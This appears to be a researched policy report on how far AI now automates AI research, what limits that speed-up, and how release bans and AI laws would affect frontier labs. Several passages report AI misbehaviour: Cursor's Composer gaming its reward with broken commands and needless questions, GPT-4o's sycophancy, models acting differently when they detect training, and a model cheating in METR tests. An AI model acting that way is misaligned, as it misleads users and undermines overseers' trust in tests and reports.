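Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026), by Jean-Stanislas Denain, Joe Kwon and Anson Ho, lists more than sixty tasks that staff at frontier laboratories do. O\*NET is a US database that describes about 1,000 jobs by their tasks. The entry closest to an AI researcher's job includes duties such as developing "solutions involving computer hardware and software", which covers nearly everything an engineer does.

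Epoch AI lists six phases of AI research: deciding what to work on, designing the ideas and specifications, building code and datasets, running training and tests, analysing the results, and communicating findings and decisions. Code is a main product only of the building phase, but researchers write it in the other phases too, for example to plot the results of an experiment. Coding can also be hard to separate from other research work, since a researcher who is editing a program may be working out why a training run failed.

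The list gives tasks but not hours, so it can't show what share of the working day is spent on code. Denain, Kwon and Ho also score each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it, though they call the scores subjective.

A 2025 forum essay, *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else*, divides AI research by how easily a company can train a model to do it. Turning instructions into code, running experiments, finding bugs and watching for anomalies all take up researchers' time, and a company can train a model to do them by scoring the results or recording its own staff at work. Coming up with good ideas is harder to train for because it may take months to find out which ideas were good. Most of the trainable work isn't writing code, although nearly all of it is done at a keyboard.

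AI also contributed to research before it wrote much of the code. *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (Epoch AI, 2024) cites 2022 work in which models supervised the training of other models or generated data for that training.

OpenAI has since used Epoch AI's phases to sort the work of its coding agents, models that carry out many steps on their own, such as editing files and starting programs. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, September 2026) reports that code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. By August, agents were also doing much more technical troubleshooting and monitoring of runs, but high-level planning remained a tiny fraction of their output.

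A second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, estimated in November how often agents completed different kinds of work without human help. The table adds figures from two articles about that report, TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* and ixbt.com's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026, in Russian). Some rows are single tasks and others are broad categories.

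| Kind of work | Agents' success rate without help | Mainly writing code? |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | No |
| Answering technical questions | 72% | No |
| Communication | 69% | No |
| Analysis | 58% | Partly |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% | Yes |
| Launching training runs | 35% | Partly |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% | Yes |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% | Yes |

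The coding work is in the lower half of the table, which undermines the assumption that AI can do the coding while people do the rest. This doesn't prove that code is harder for AI than analysis, because staff choose what to hand over and may give agents their hardest programming problems.

### What the laboratories' figures count

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic previewed its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

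The figure covers lines merged into production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. The company considers it conservative because its records have gaps and some of the remaining lines came from simpler programs rather than people. Anthropic's leaders have given estimates of 90% or more, which include scripts and experimental code. Researchers write a lot of such code to try out ideas, so the production figure leaves out some of the code most typical of research.

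Earlier figures show how much the definition matters. When Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI was writing 90% of the code on many of its teams, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that only a minority of teams had reached that level and that the company-wide average for merged code was closer to 50%. In January 2026 an Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that the company-wide figure was between 70% and 90%. Microsoft's chief executive had put his own company's figure at about 30% in April 2025.

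In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. In a March poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent estimated they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller.

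Such estimates deserve caution. METR reviewed a different staff survey, from Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and found that it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's own research had shown that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get. METR also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

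Anthropic's newer index is meant to measure research work as a whole. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that by August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, on which level 3 means AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, where AI "leads", it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises. At level 5, it works with little or no human involvement. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, but none had reached level 5.

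Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal documents. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-produced work. Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls the figure the clearest sign yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But the index measures who does the work rather than how fast it gets done. Claude can lead a task without saving any time if a person spends as long supervising it as they would have spent doing it.

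OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The term does not imply that the system does so reliably. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. By October, agents were completing 35% of tasks of that length on their own, up from 13% in March. For tasks of two to four hours, the rate had risen from 23% to 46%.

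OpenAI also reported that the share of its compute used for internal coding inference, which means running models to help its own staff write code, grew 100-fold in six months, according to The Decoder. Since a share can't exceed 100%, this one must have started at 1% or less. Over the same period, the volume of text that agents processed and produced grew about 22-fold. OpenAI concedes that these numbers don't directly measure research progress.

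There are few independent measurements to compare with these accounts. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says the available information depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from companies. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) adds that the existing data, mostly benchmark scores, may not reflect how companies automate their work. The scores also do not show whether automation speeds up work on new capabilities more than work on safety.

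### The bottleneck formula

Suppose that a research project takes one unit of time, that a share p of this is coding, and that AI makes the coding s times as fast. The coding now takes p/s, and everything else still takes 1 − p. The whole project is faster by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Under Amdahl's law, from computer science, how much faster coding speeds up research depends on the share of research time spent coding. If coding takes up 40% of a project's time and becomes ten times as fast, the project takes 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64 of the original time, so research runs about 1.6 times as fast. If coding takes up 80%, the project takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 as long, and research runs about 3.6 times as fast.

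Speeding up coding further would help much less. If coding takes 40% of research time, even instant coding would make research only 1.7 times as fast, because the other 60% would take as long as before. If coding takes 80%, the limit is 5 times as fast.

Anthropic's 80% is the share of the code that Claude writes, so it is not an estimate of p, the share of the research that is coding. If coding is 40% of the work and Claude does 80% of that coding ten times as fast, only 32% of the project speeds up, and the project as a whole goes about 1.4 times as fast.

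The formula assumes that the steps of a project follow one another, that AI changes only the coding step, and that the team does the same project as before. Each assumption can fail. Agents now monitor training runs and analyse results as well as write code, so AI can speed up more of the work than just the coding, which would raise the result.

Checking the code would reduce the speed-up. Anthropic found that human code review became a bottleneck once its staff were producing more code. In the 40% example, if review adds work equal to a tenth of the original project, the speed-up falls from about 1.6 to 1.35. Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed change first, which should reduce the extra work. In a test, this review would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's website.

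People also use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one kind of error. The supervising engineer estimated that the job would have taken a person four years. Anthropic didn't save four years of research time, because it was unlikely to assign anyone to the job for that long.

### Can more researchers make up for a shortage of chips?

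Researchers spend some of the remaining time waiting for experiments to run. If waiting takes up half of a project, speeding up everything else can at most double the project's speed. Researchers can start something else while they wait, and by mid-October more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once. But if everyone starts more experiments, they need more chips in total.

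Erdil and Barnett calculated that research output could rise at most fivefold with a fixed stock of chips, using an elasticity between capital and labour of 0.7 from American factories. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, cite a 2025 study by Young that estimates this elasticity at around 0.4 to 0.5. In the same formula, these values would lower the ceiling to between 1.6 and 2 times the starting output.

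But Young's estimate isn't for AI laboratories either, and there are reasons to expect a different value there. A good researcher can often find a smaller experiment that answers the same question or make a program use its chips more efficiently, so with enough skill a laboratory could get more out of the chips it has. However, even skilled researchers still have to test their ideas at full size.

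Jones and Tonetti's main argument is that the slowest tasks, or "weak links", limit output even when machines do the rest extremely well. In their model of the economy, every task is necessary and none can fully replace another. In their simulation, output is only 4% higher by 2040 than it would have been without AI-driven acceleration, and 19% higher by 2060. They warn that these numbers are very preliminary, in part because they asked ChatGPT to estimate how quickly automation spreads.

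Another finding from the same study supports the case for faster progress. If American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, essentially all of their productivity growth up to 2023 (the growth that extra labour and equipment don't explain) would not have happened. Weak links held growth back, but companies kept automating them. In an AI laboratory, p can likewise rise from year to year as agents take over more of the work.

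A survey of 101 people in OpenAI's research organisation provides some indirect evidence about how scarce chips are. The company asked what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount, so they were willing to lose a larger share of their colleagues than of their chips.

These answers also imply a limit on how much the agents help. If a team with 30% less compute still gets at least 70% as much done, then someone who would give up no more than 30% of the team's compute must think that agents multiply its output by at most 1/0.7, or about 1.4. That is far below the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported, though the two surveys asked different questions at different companies. Anthropic asked about each person's own output, which can rise a lot while the team still waits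 for reviews, decisions and chips. Three months is also too short for a team to reorganise around the agents or their absence.

Agents also use compute. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher's agents used about $2,400 worth a day in October, and those of the heaviest tenth of users used $23,000 or more. OpenAI pays less for its own use, but the chips that run an agent can't run an experiment at the same time. A laboratory that replaces researchers' labour with agents therefore uses chips for that labour as well as for experiments.

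### More code and faster progress

Anthropic does not expect research progress to grow in proportion to code. If code were the main limit on research, the company's eightfold increase in code should have dramatically accelerated progress in its models. There is a queue for code review, and staff now come up with far more ideas and projects than the company can pursue.

At OpenAI, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026. The company notes that researchers were using more agents by then but also had much more compute, so the agents can't account for the whole increase.

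According to ixbt.com, OpenAI's frontier models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates the trend since late 2024 at 14 points a year. OpenAI's figure is about 17% higher, though some of the difference may come from the different versions of the index or the different periods. Nobody can say how much slower progress would have been without agents, because improvements may get harder to find as models get better. Still, the difference is small compared with the growth in code.

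In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reaches a similar judgement from a wider range of evidence. He thinks AI has made AI researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to accelerate progress greatly.

Running a research programme also takes more than good programming. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes especially fast AI progress on software tasks that can be enormous but are easy to check and don't need many new ideas. Its author expects AI to complete half of such tasks by the end of 2026, even when they would take a person years, but gives a little under a 30% chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028.

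METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and concluded that it would not enable fully automated AI research. METR also tried to measure the model's time horizon, meaning how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Excluding attempts in which the model cheated, the estimate was 71 hours, with a plausible range of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR didn't consider this a robust measurement and relied partly on other benchmarks and the long-term trend. OpenAI has released stronger models since then.

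### Whether the feedback loop can sustain itself

When AI is used to improve AI, whether progress can keep accelerating depends on how large a further improvement each gain leads to. Suppose a 10% improvement in the models lets researchers find a further 5% with the same chips, which leads to another 2.5%, and so on. The gains add up to about 20% and then stop. If each improvement instead leads to another at least as large, the process sustains itself.

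The economist Tom Cunningham compares agents to people picking apples. Each generation of models can reach apples up to a certain height. The agents pick those quickly, then get much less from further effort until a better model arrives or people have new ideas. On this view, agents can do research on their own without starting a self-sustaining loop, because the laboratory soon gets more from spending on human researchers again.

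In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent work for about two days on the code for training a small language model. It tried around 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, which together cut training time by roughly 11%. Karpathy had not found these improvements himself, but he didn't consider them groundbreaking. In a public contest to train a similar model as fast as possible, two of the contributions from AI systems each cut training time by about 1%. A training method that people devised in 2024 cut it by 21%, and developers later adopted the method for some very large models.

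Anthropic replies that AI rarely advances through great insights. Most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and Claude is good at this. In one test, the company gives Claude the code that trains a small model and asks it to make it run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. (Anthropic cautions that the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original code was.)

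Claude agents have also run a research project in which people chose only the problem and the scoring method. The agents had to find out how well a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers, working for about a week, closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's own performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of compute. But the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models, a serious limitation for a company that wants to improve its frontier model.

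The evidence about judgement is mixed. Anthropic looked at 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked its models what they would have done next. Its best model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time in November 2025, and 64% by April 2026. But in 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

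According to ixbt.com, OpenAI researchers who work on post-training and safety credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Pretraining researchers said they had developed some of the solutions together with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one said Codex had suggested important ideas. Another thought people were still better at choosing which ideas to pursue but was not at all sure this would last.

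Agents are completing more tasks alone and sometimes contributing ideas, so the loop is getting stronger, but these results don't show that each improvement leads to another as large. The bottleneck formula also shows why the last tasks to be automated matter so much. If AI did 90% of the work instantly, research could be at most ten times as fast, and at 95%, at most twenty times. These limits account only for people's work, and a shortage of chips could hold research well below them.

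Agents can do all of this without a public release, though customers' money still helps to pay for the chips.

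## How public use feeds back into better models

Releasing a model can help its maker build a better one. Customers' payments buy chips, their reactions to the model's answers can become training material, and engineers learn from their complaints what to fix. A release also helps other companies, which can train their own models on the released model's output. A law against releases would cut off all of these benefits, but the effects of losing each would differ greatly in size and speed.

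### Revenue and the prospect of revenue

Customers pay Anthropic for using Claude, and investors and lenders advance money because they expect customers to pay much more later. Research spends both.

So far, customers have funded more of Anthropic's spending than investors have. According to Mowshowitz's blog post *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the company had raised about $141 billion and still had about $131 billion, so it had used about $10 billion of investors' money. Its revenue from the start of 2025 to June 2026 was about $21 billion.

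That income could fall quickly. The Indian Express reports that about 80% of the income in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage, and many of them can cut their bills by using Claude less. The company also says in its prospectus that it has to keep releasing more capable models to attract customers.

Investment also depends on sales, but on those expected several years from now. PitchBook (2026), a firm that analyses private companies, estimated that Anthropic's $965 billion valuation assumed revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030, five to seven times its annualised revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

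Lenders make a similar bet. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books on what it costs to build* (2026) describes deals in which a company set up for the purpose borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic, while the chipmaker Broadcom backs the debt. The first deal raised $35 billion, and Broadcom has announced another worth $63 billion. The lenders get their money back only if Anthropic can pay the rent or Broadcom covers the debt.

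Investors who care about 2030 may still tolerate a bad half-year, and some laboratories have a parent company with other income, such as Google's advertising revenue. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. An investor who believes in that plan might fund research through a long gap in sales if the gap seemed likely to end.

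### Users' reactions as training material

The company that makes Cursor, a program for writing code, says it uses people's reactions to the program's suggestions as training data. As a programmer types, a model called Tab predicts the next edit and may show it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key or ignore. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day, so Cursor collects a lot of evidence about which suggestions people want.

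Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the training with a simplified example. Suppose Cursor wants the model to show a suggestion only if the user has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. The model gets a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

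0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%. A model trained to collect as much reward as possible therefore learns to make good suggestions and to show nothing when it has none. (Cursor's real formula also takes account of how long the suggestion is.)

This kind of reinforcement learning needs examples from the current version of the model, because reactions to an older version don't show how people would respond to the new one's suggestions. Cursor therefore has to give each version to users before it can train the next. In September 2025, one round took between an hour and a half and two hours. Because deployment is a step in this kind of training, a ban on offering the model to users would stop the training the same day.

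The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted a 28% larger share of them. If the number of requests stayed the same, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The gain came from leaving out suggestions that people didn't want. Programmers will have been glad of that, but it doesn't show that the new model could write any code that the old one couldn't.

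Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, a coding agent, and produced a new version every five hours. Cursor explains that it didn't train Composer entirely in simulations because it is much easier to simulate a computer than the person using it. According to a summary on daily.dev, a news site for programmers, the agent's edits then stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and responses arrived about 10% sooner.

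Composer also learned to exploit the scoring. It sometimes issued broken commands, which let it avoid the penalty for a bad edit. It also asked unnecessary questions to put off edits the user might dislike.

OpenAI's use of feedback from ChatGPT users went less well. On April 25, 2025, it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers call this sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025), it explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. It said that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Trials with a small number of users had gone well, and OpenAI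 released the update even though some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

The ratings were only one of several changes, so the case doesn't prove that they alone caused the problem. It does show that more user feedback can make a model worse, because people rate how an answer strikes them and often can't tell whether it is correct. A better signal is whether an edit is still in the code a week later, but few products have anything like it.

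Frontier companies also have other ways to get training material. Jain notes that most providers use fixed datasets or paid raters and release a new model only every few months. For programming and mathematics, a company can grade answers automatically by running the code or checking the result, and its own engineers use the models all day. Customers' data is harder to replace in fields where the company has few experts, such as law or nursing, though it can pay lawyers and nurses to try the model. Losing users' data would therefore probably make a frontier company's products somewhat worse but reduce its frontier capability rather little.

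### Failures that appear in use

Users' complaints can also lead engineers to change the model or its tools. Cognition, a company that makes AI programming tools, trained a model to find bugs. Users complained that it kept reporting bugs in correct code that it could have ruled out by looking up the definition of a single variable. The engineers realised that the model had no quick way to look up definitions, so they built tools for this, added them to both the product and the training setup, and retrained the model.

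Real use can reveal things that tests miss because a model may behave differently in a test. In *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, an interview published by the venture-capital firm Sequoia Capital, Federico Cassano explains that a model can sometimes detect whether its surroundings are real or simulated. It then behaves differently in training than with customers, so its trainers copy a real user's computer as closely as they can.

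Customers also do things that a company's staff would not. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its rules. Their activity can show the company where its safeguards fail, though only after people have got past them.

A laboratory can find many failures without a public release, as Anthropic's staff did with Mythos Preview. But a small group is unlikely to see rare failures often enough to understand them. If a failure occurs once in 100,000 sessions, staff who run 10,000 sessions a day will see it about once every ten days, while customers who run ten million sessions a day will see it about a hundred times a day.

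On long tasks, fixing rare faults makes a model more capable as well as more reliable. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a hundred-step task without an error in about 37% of attempts. At 99.9% per step, it will succeed in about 90%. If public use helps engineers remove the last errors, it can extend what the model can do on its own. Nobody has published a measurement of how much of the recent progress on long tasks came from fixing errors found through public use.

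### Rivals that train on a released model

A released model can also improve other companies' models. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model, records the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. This is cheaper than finding the answers from scratch. In reinforcement learning, a model may fail a hard task hundreds of times before it succeeds, and a developer who copies the successful answer doesn't have to pay for the failed attempts.

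Anthropic claims that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. If each exchange contained 2,000 tokens and the price averaged $50 per million tokens, collecting them would have cost about $1.3 million. OpenAI's final training runs in 2024 cost about $500 million. This comparison makes distillation look better than it is, because the imitator still needs its own model to train, and the answers pass on only part of what the stronger model can do. Still, a follower could save far more than $1.3 million on experiments.

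A company whose model is copied through distillation also earns money from the copying. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026) calls distillation's contribution to Anthropic's revenue an unresolved question, because the amended prospectus gives no further detail on it. Anthropic has been trying to limit the practice, for instance by having Fable 5 pass apparent copying attempts to an older model. This can slow imitators without withholding the model from everybody else, but only when the company detects their attempts.

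Downloadable weights help followers more directly. Cursor built Composer by taking an open-source model, training it further and then specialising it on the way people use Cursor, which got a useful product to customers quickly. Sequoia Capital's website credits Composer with "frontier-class coding performance", which is a generous description from an investor. Even so, a small company could build a competitive product without paying for pretraining, the most expensive stage, because someone else had released the pretrained weights.

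If a government blocked the release of new models, the leading laboratory could still use its best model for its own research, but its followers could not copy that model's answers or build on its weights. A ban on releases may therefore slow followers more than the leader and widen the gap between them.

It is hard to judge how much wider the gap between the leader and its followers would become. Followers could go on copying older models that were still on sale, and ideas also spread through published papers and staff who change jobs. If the ban applied in only one country, laboratories elsewhere could continue to release weights, and the companies under the ban could learn from them. A leader with a larger advantage might also feel less pressure to hurry, which would slow progress at the frontier. That effect depends on how managers respond to competition, so no one can calculate it from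 the technology.

### Anthropic under two six-month bans

Anthropic's accounts make it possible to estimate how a ban would affect a frontier company. Suppose one of two rules applies from January to June 2027. The first forbids new releases but lets Anthropic keep selling the models already on the market. The second bars Anthropic from running any model for customers. Under both, staff may train and use any model internally.

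In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue exceeded the $16.3 billion it earned in the whole first half, and its compute costs exceeded the first half's $8.95 billion, so the newer numbers are a better guide to 2027. Revenue at the third-quarter rate would be about $34 billion over six months. Of the $900.9 billion Anthropic has committed to pay, $70.7 billion is due in the year to September 2027, or about $35 billion in six months if the payments are spread evenly. (An earlier newspaper tally of up to $807 billion over about ten years included some conditional agreements.) Costs other than compute and a non-cash charge for donations came to about $5.6 billion in the third quarter, so $11 billion is a reasonable upper estimate for half a year.

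Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that it had $146.6 billion available by the end of September, including a credit line. Hindustan Times puts the credit line at $15 billion, which leaves about $132 billion of the company's own money. In November, Anthropic's first public share sale raised another $91.6 billion before fees, according to Ekonomist's *Dev halka arzın ardından gözler yapay zeka şirketinin hisselerinde* (2026). Together with the company's own money, that makes about $223 billion.

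| Over six months | No new releases, sales stay level | No new releases, sales halve | No serving at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $34 billion | $17 billion | $0 |
| Compute payments due | $35 billion | $35 billion | $35 billion |
| Pay and other costs, at most | $11 billion | $11 billion | $11 billion |
| Shortfall | $12 billion | $29 billion | $46 billion |
| Reserves left from $223 billion | $211 billion | $194 billion | $177 billion |

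Anthropic could afford either ban, because even six months without customers would use up only about a fifth of its reserves. It would spend more than it earned even if sales stayed level, because it has ordered computing for a much larger business than it had in the third quarter.

The first rule's effect on Anthropic's sales would depend on which other companies had to obey it. If every company had to stop releasing models, Anthropic's customers would have nothing newer to switch to, and sales might hold up well. If the rule applied only to Anthropic, many customers could move to rivals, because most of its revenue comes from models less than six months old, and it would have none by the end of the ban. It might also have to cut prices. Price reductions and discounts had already reduced its revenue growth by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, Nolan reports.

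Under the second rule, Anthropic could move its serving chips to training, research and internal use, which would raise compute spending on that work by at most about 50%. Many of the chips would suit the work because much of it, like serving, consists of running models.

The formula that Erdil and Barnett used for research output gives a rough estimate that, with equal weight on researchers and compute, 50% more compute and the same researchers would raise output by about 20%. The estimate hardly changes for elasticities between 0.4 and 0.7. Over six months, a 20% gain is worth about five extra weeks of research. If chips were the only constraint on research, the gain would be the full 50%, or three months' worth. Moving the chips to new work would take time, and the laboratory would lose its customers' feedback, but a six-month ban on serving could still plausibly make the best internal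 model arrive slightly earlier. The first rule would speed up research less, because the chips would still be in use serving customers.

A competitor with only three months of reserves would have to cut research almost immediately or find a buyer, while Google could fund its laboratory from its other businesses. The ban could therefore leave frontier AI development to the richest companies.

### When the money would run out

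If the ban on serving continued, Anthropic would start to have trouble paying for its compute contracts. After one year without revenue, it would have spent about $93 billion of its $223 billion on compute and other costs. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost about $103 billion a year on average once the suppliers have delivered the capacity. With compute costs at that level, the remaining $130 billion would last roughly another year.

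Anthropic could extend this period somewhat. Its agreement with SpaceXAI costs about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, and either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027. Its contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft have no such cancellation clause. Anthropic can also borrow up to $77 billion from Amazon, Broadcom and Google through convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. That would pay for several more months, provided those companies still wanted shares in a laboratory with no customers.

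Anthropic states in its prospectus that it must grow its customer base to support its commitments, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Early in 2026, Dario Amodei said the company would go bankrupt if its revenue grew fivefold in a year when it had planned for tenfold growth. Anthropic has since raised a great deal of money, but it has also signed much larger contracts.

Expectations about how long a ban would last could affect research before the cash ran out. Anthropic buys its capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it. If investors and lenders came to believe that the ban would last, they could refuse within weeks to finance the next data centre, but the laboratory would be short of chips only a year or more later. Until then, it could keep training models on the chips it already had, including those that used to serve customers.

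A ban would therefore affect a rich laboratory's products and its competitors within months. Training of the kind Cursor does would stop immediately, engineers would hear about fewer rare faults, and followers would have no new model to copy. Losing revenue would slow the frontier far more, but the effect would take a year or two at a company with Anthropic's reserves. A government that wanted to slow frontier research within six months would have to restrict the research itself or the chips it runs on.

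## Where AI laws draw the line between development and deployment

A law can slow frontier research directly only if it applies to something a company does before release. Release triggers most of the main duties in AI law, although several newer laws also cover internal use. No frontier AI law in force in the European Union or the United States in December 2026 requires a company to get permission before training a model or using one for its own research.

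### "Own use" and research in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has two main triggers. "Placing on the market" means supplying an AI system or model on the EU market for the first time. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system "for own use". A system is a model plus the software that lets people or other programs work with it. A company that gives its own engineers a new coding agent has therefore arguably put a system into service, even if it never sells the agent.

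The EU AI Act does not mention internal deployment by name. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), which summarizes a legal memorandum published that December, calls the Act's application to internal models "an open question" and presents four readings of Article 2(1) under which it would apply. A company might put a system into service by making it available for its own use in the EU. It might also place a system on the market by making it available for business there, including its own. The Act covers users in the EU, which could include the European staff of an American laboratory. It also covers foreign developers if people in the EU use their system's output.

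On these readings, if an engineer in a European office used Mythos Preview in February 2026, Anthropic may have had duties under the Act months before it sold a model of that class.

The argument is harder to make for models than for systems. The duties written for frontier models apply to "general-purpose AI models", and Article 2(1) mentions only placing those models on the market. Apollo Research relies on Recital 97, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the Act, which help courts interpret it but create no duties. Under that recital, a company's own model counts as placed on the market when the company builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Staff can do little with a model that hasn't been built into a system, so nearly every model in serious internal use would qualify.

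The rest of Recital 97 makes this less certain, because a regulator and a laboratory could both find support in it. It exempts a company's own model when used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But it adds that models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable ones, should always be subject to the relevant duties. It also excludes models used only for research, development and prototyping before they reach the market.

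The Act also has two exemptions for research. One of them, Article 2(6), excludes systems and models that a developer makes and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The Act doesn't define scientific research, so Apollo Research borrows a definition from EU chemicals law, which covers only small-scale work done under controlled conditions and not aimed at a product. That would exempt a simulation of how a fruit fly walks, but not a model that helps to build the next commercial chatbot. Apollo Research accepts, however, that the European Commission could choose a broader definition that includes research on the scale of the Large Hadron Collider.

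Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Apollo Research interprets this exemption as ending once staff start to use the model in their work. That point is hard to identify in practice because staff may use a snapshot of the model while training continues. Apollo Research leaves open how much of pretraining and post-training the exemption covers.

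Kwon and Casper read the Act in much the same way, but they cite the Apollo memorandum for several of these points, so their reading is not independent. They describe the boundaries as untested.

Companies can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act's rules for general-purpose models. Signatories agree to assess serious risks "along the entire model lifecycle", including development. They must also report serious incidents, even those involving a model they never release, but they have to submit the detailed report on a model's abilities and test results only when they place the model on the market. For an internal model, officials mainly receive the company's safety framework, which the Code describes as a "high-level description" of its procedures. Officials could therefore learn how a company manages risk in general without learning what its best model can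 do.

### Duties on internal use in American states

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, explicitly covers internal use. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). The law defines "deploying" a model as making it available to a third party. A developer has to publish a report on a new model's risks before deploying it, so it doesn't have to publish one for a model that stays inside the company.

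Four other duties do apply to internal models. A large developer must explain in its published safety framework how it assesses catastrophic risk "resulting from the internal use of its frontier models", including the risk that a model evades oversight. It must review its assessments before it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". It must state in its incident reports whether internal use was involved. Every quarter, it must send the state a confidential summary of its assessments of risks from internal use.

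SB 53 doesn't define "extensively". Kwon and Casper point out that the word could refer to how long staff use a model, how much they use it, how many other systems it works with or how far the company relies on its output. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to more of its staff after the 24-hour review in February 2026, it had to judge for itself whether their use would be extensive.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its duties on internal use are nearly identical to those in California's SB 53, and it also leaves "extensively" undefined. It gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Large developers must also file a statement with the state before "developing, deploying, or operating" a frontier model in New York, and renew it every two years. No duty in SB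 53 starts that early, but developers only have to identify themselves and don't need to wait for approval. The law covers only models with some connection to the state.

Illinois' SB 315, passed in 2026, was the first state law to require annual independent audits of whether developers comply with its safeguards. The audits begin in 2028. Auditors can check internal use only where those safeguards cover it, but that would still be better than a summary the company writes about itself.

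All three state laws rely mostly on disclosure. They don't limit how quickly a developer that files its documents on time can train its next model.

### China's exemption for unreleased models

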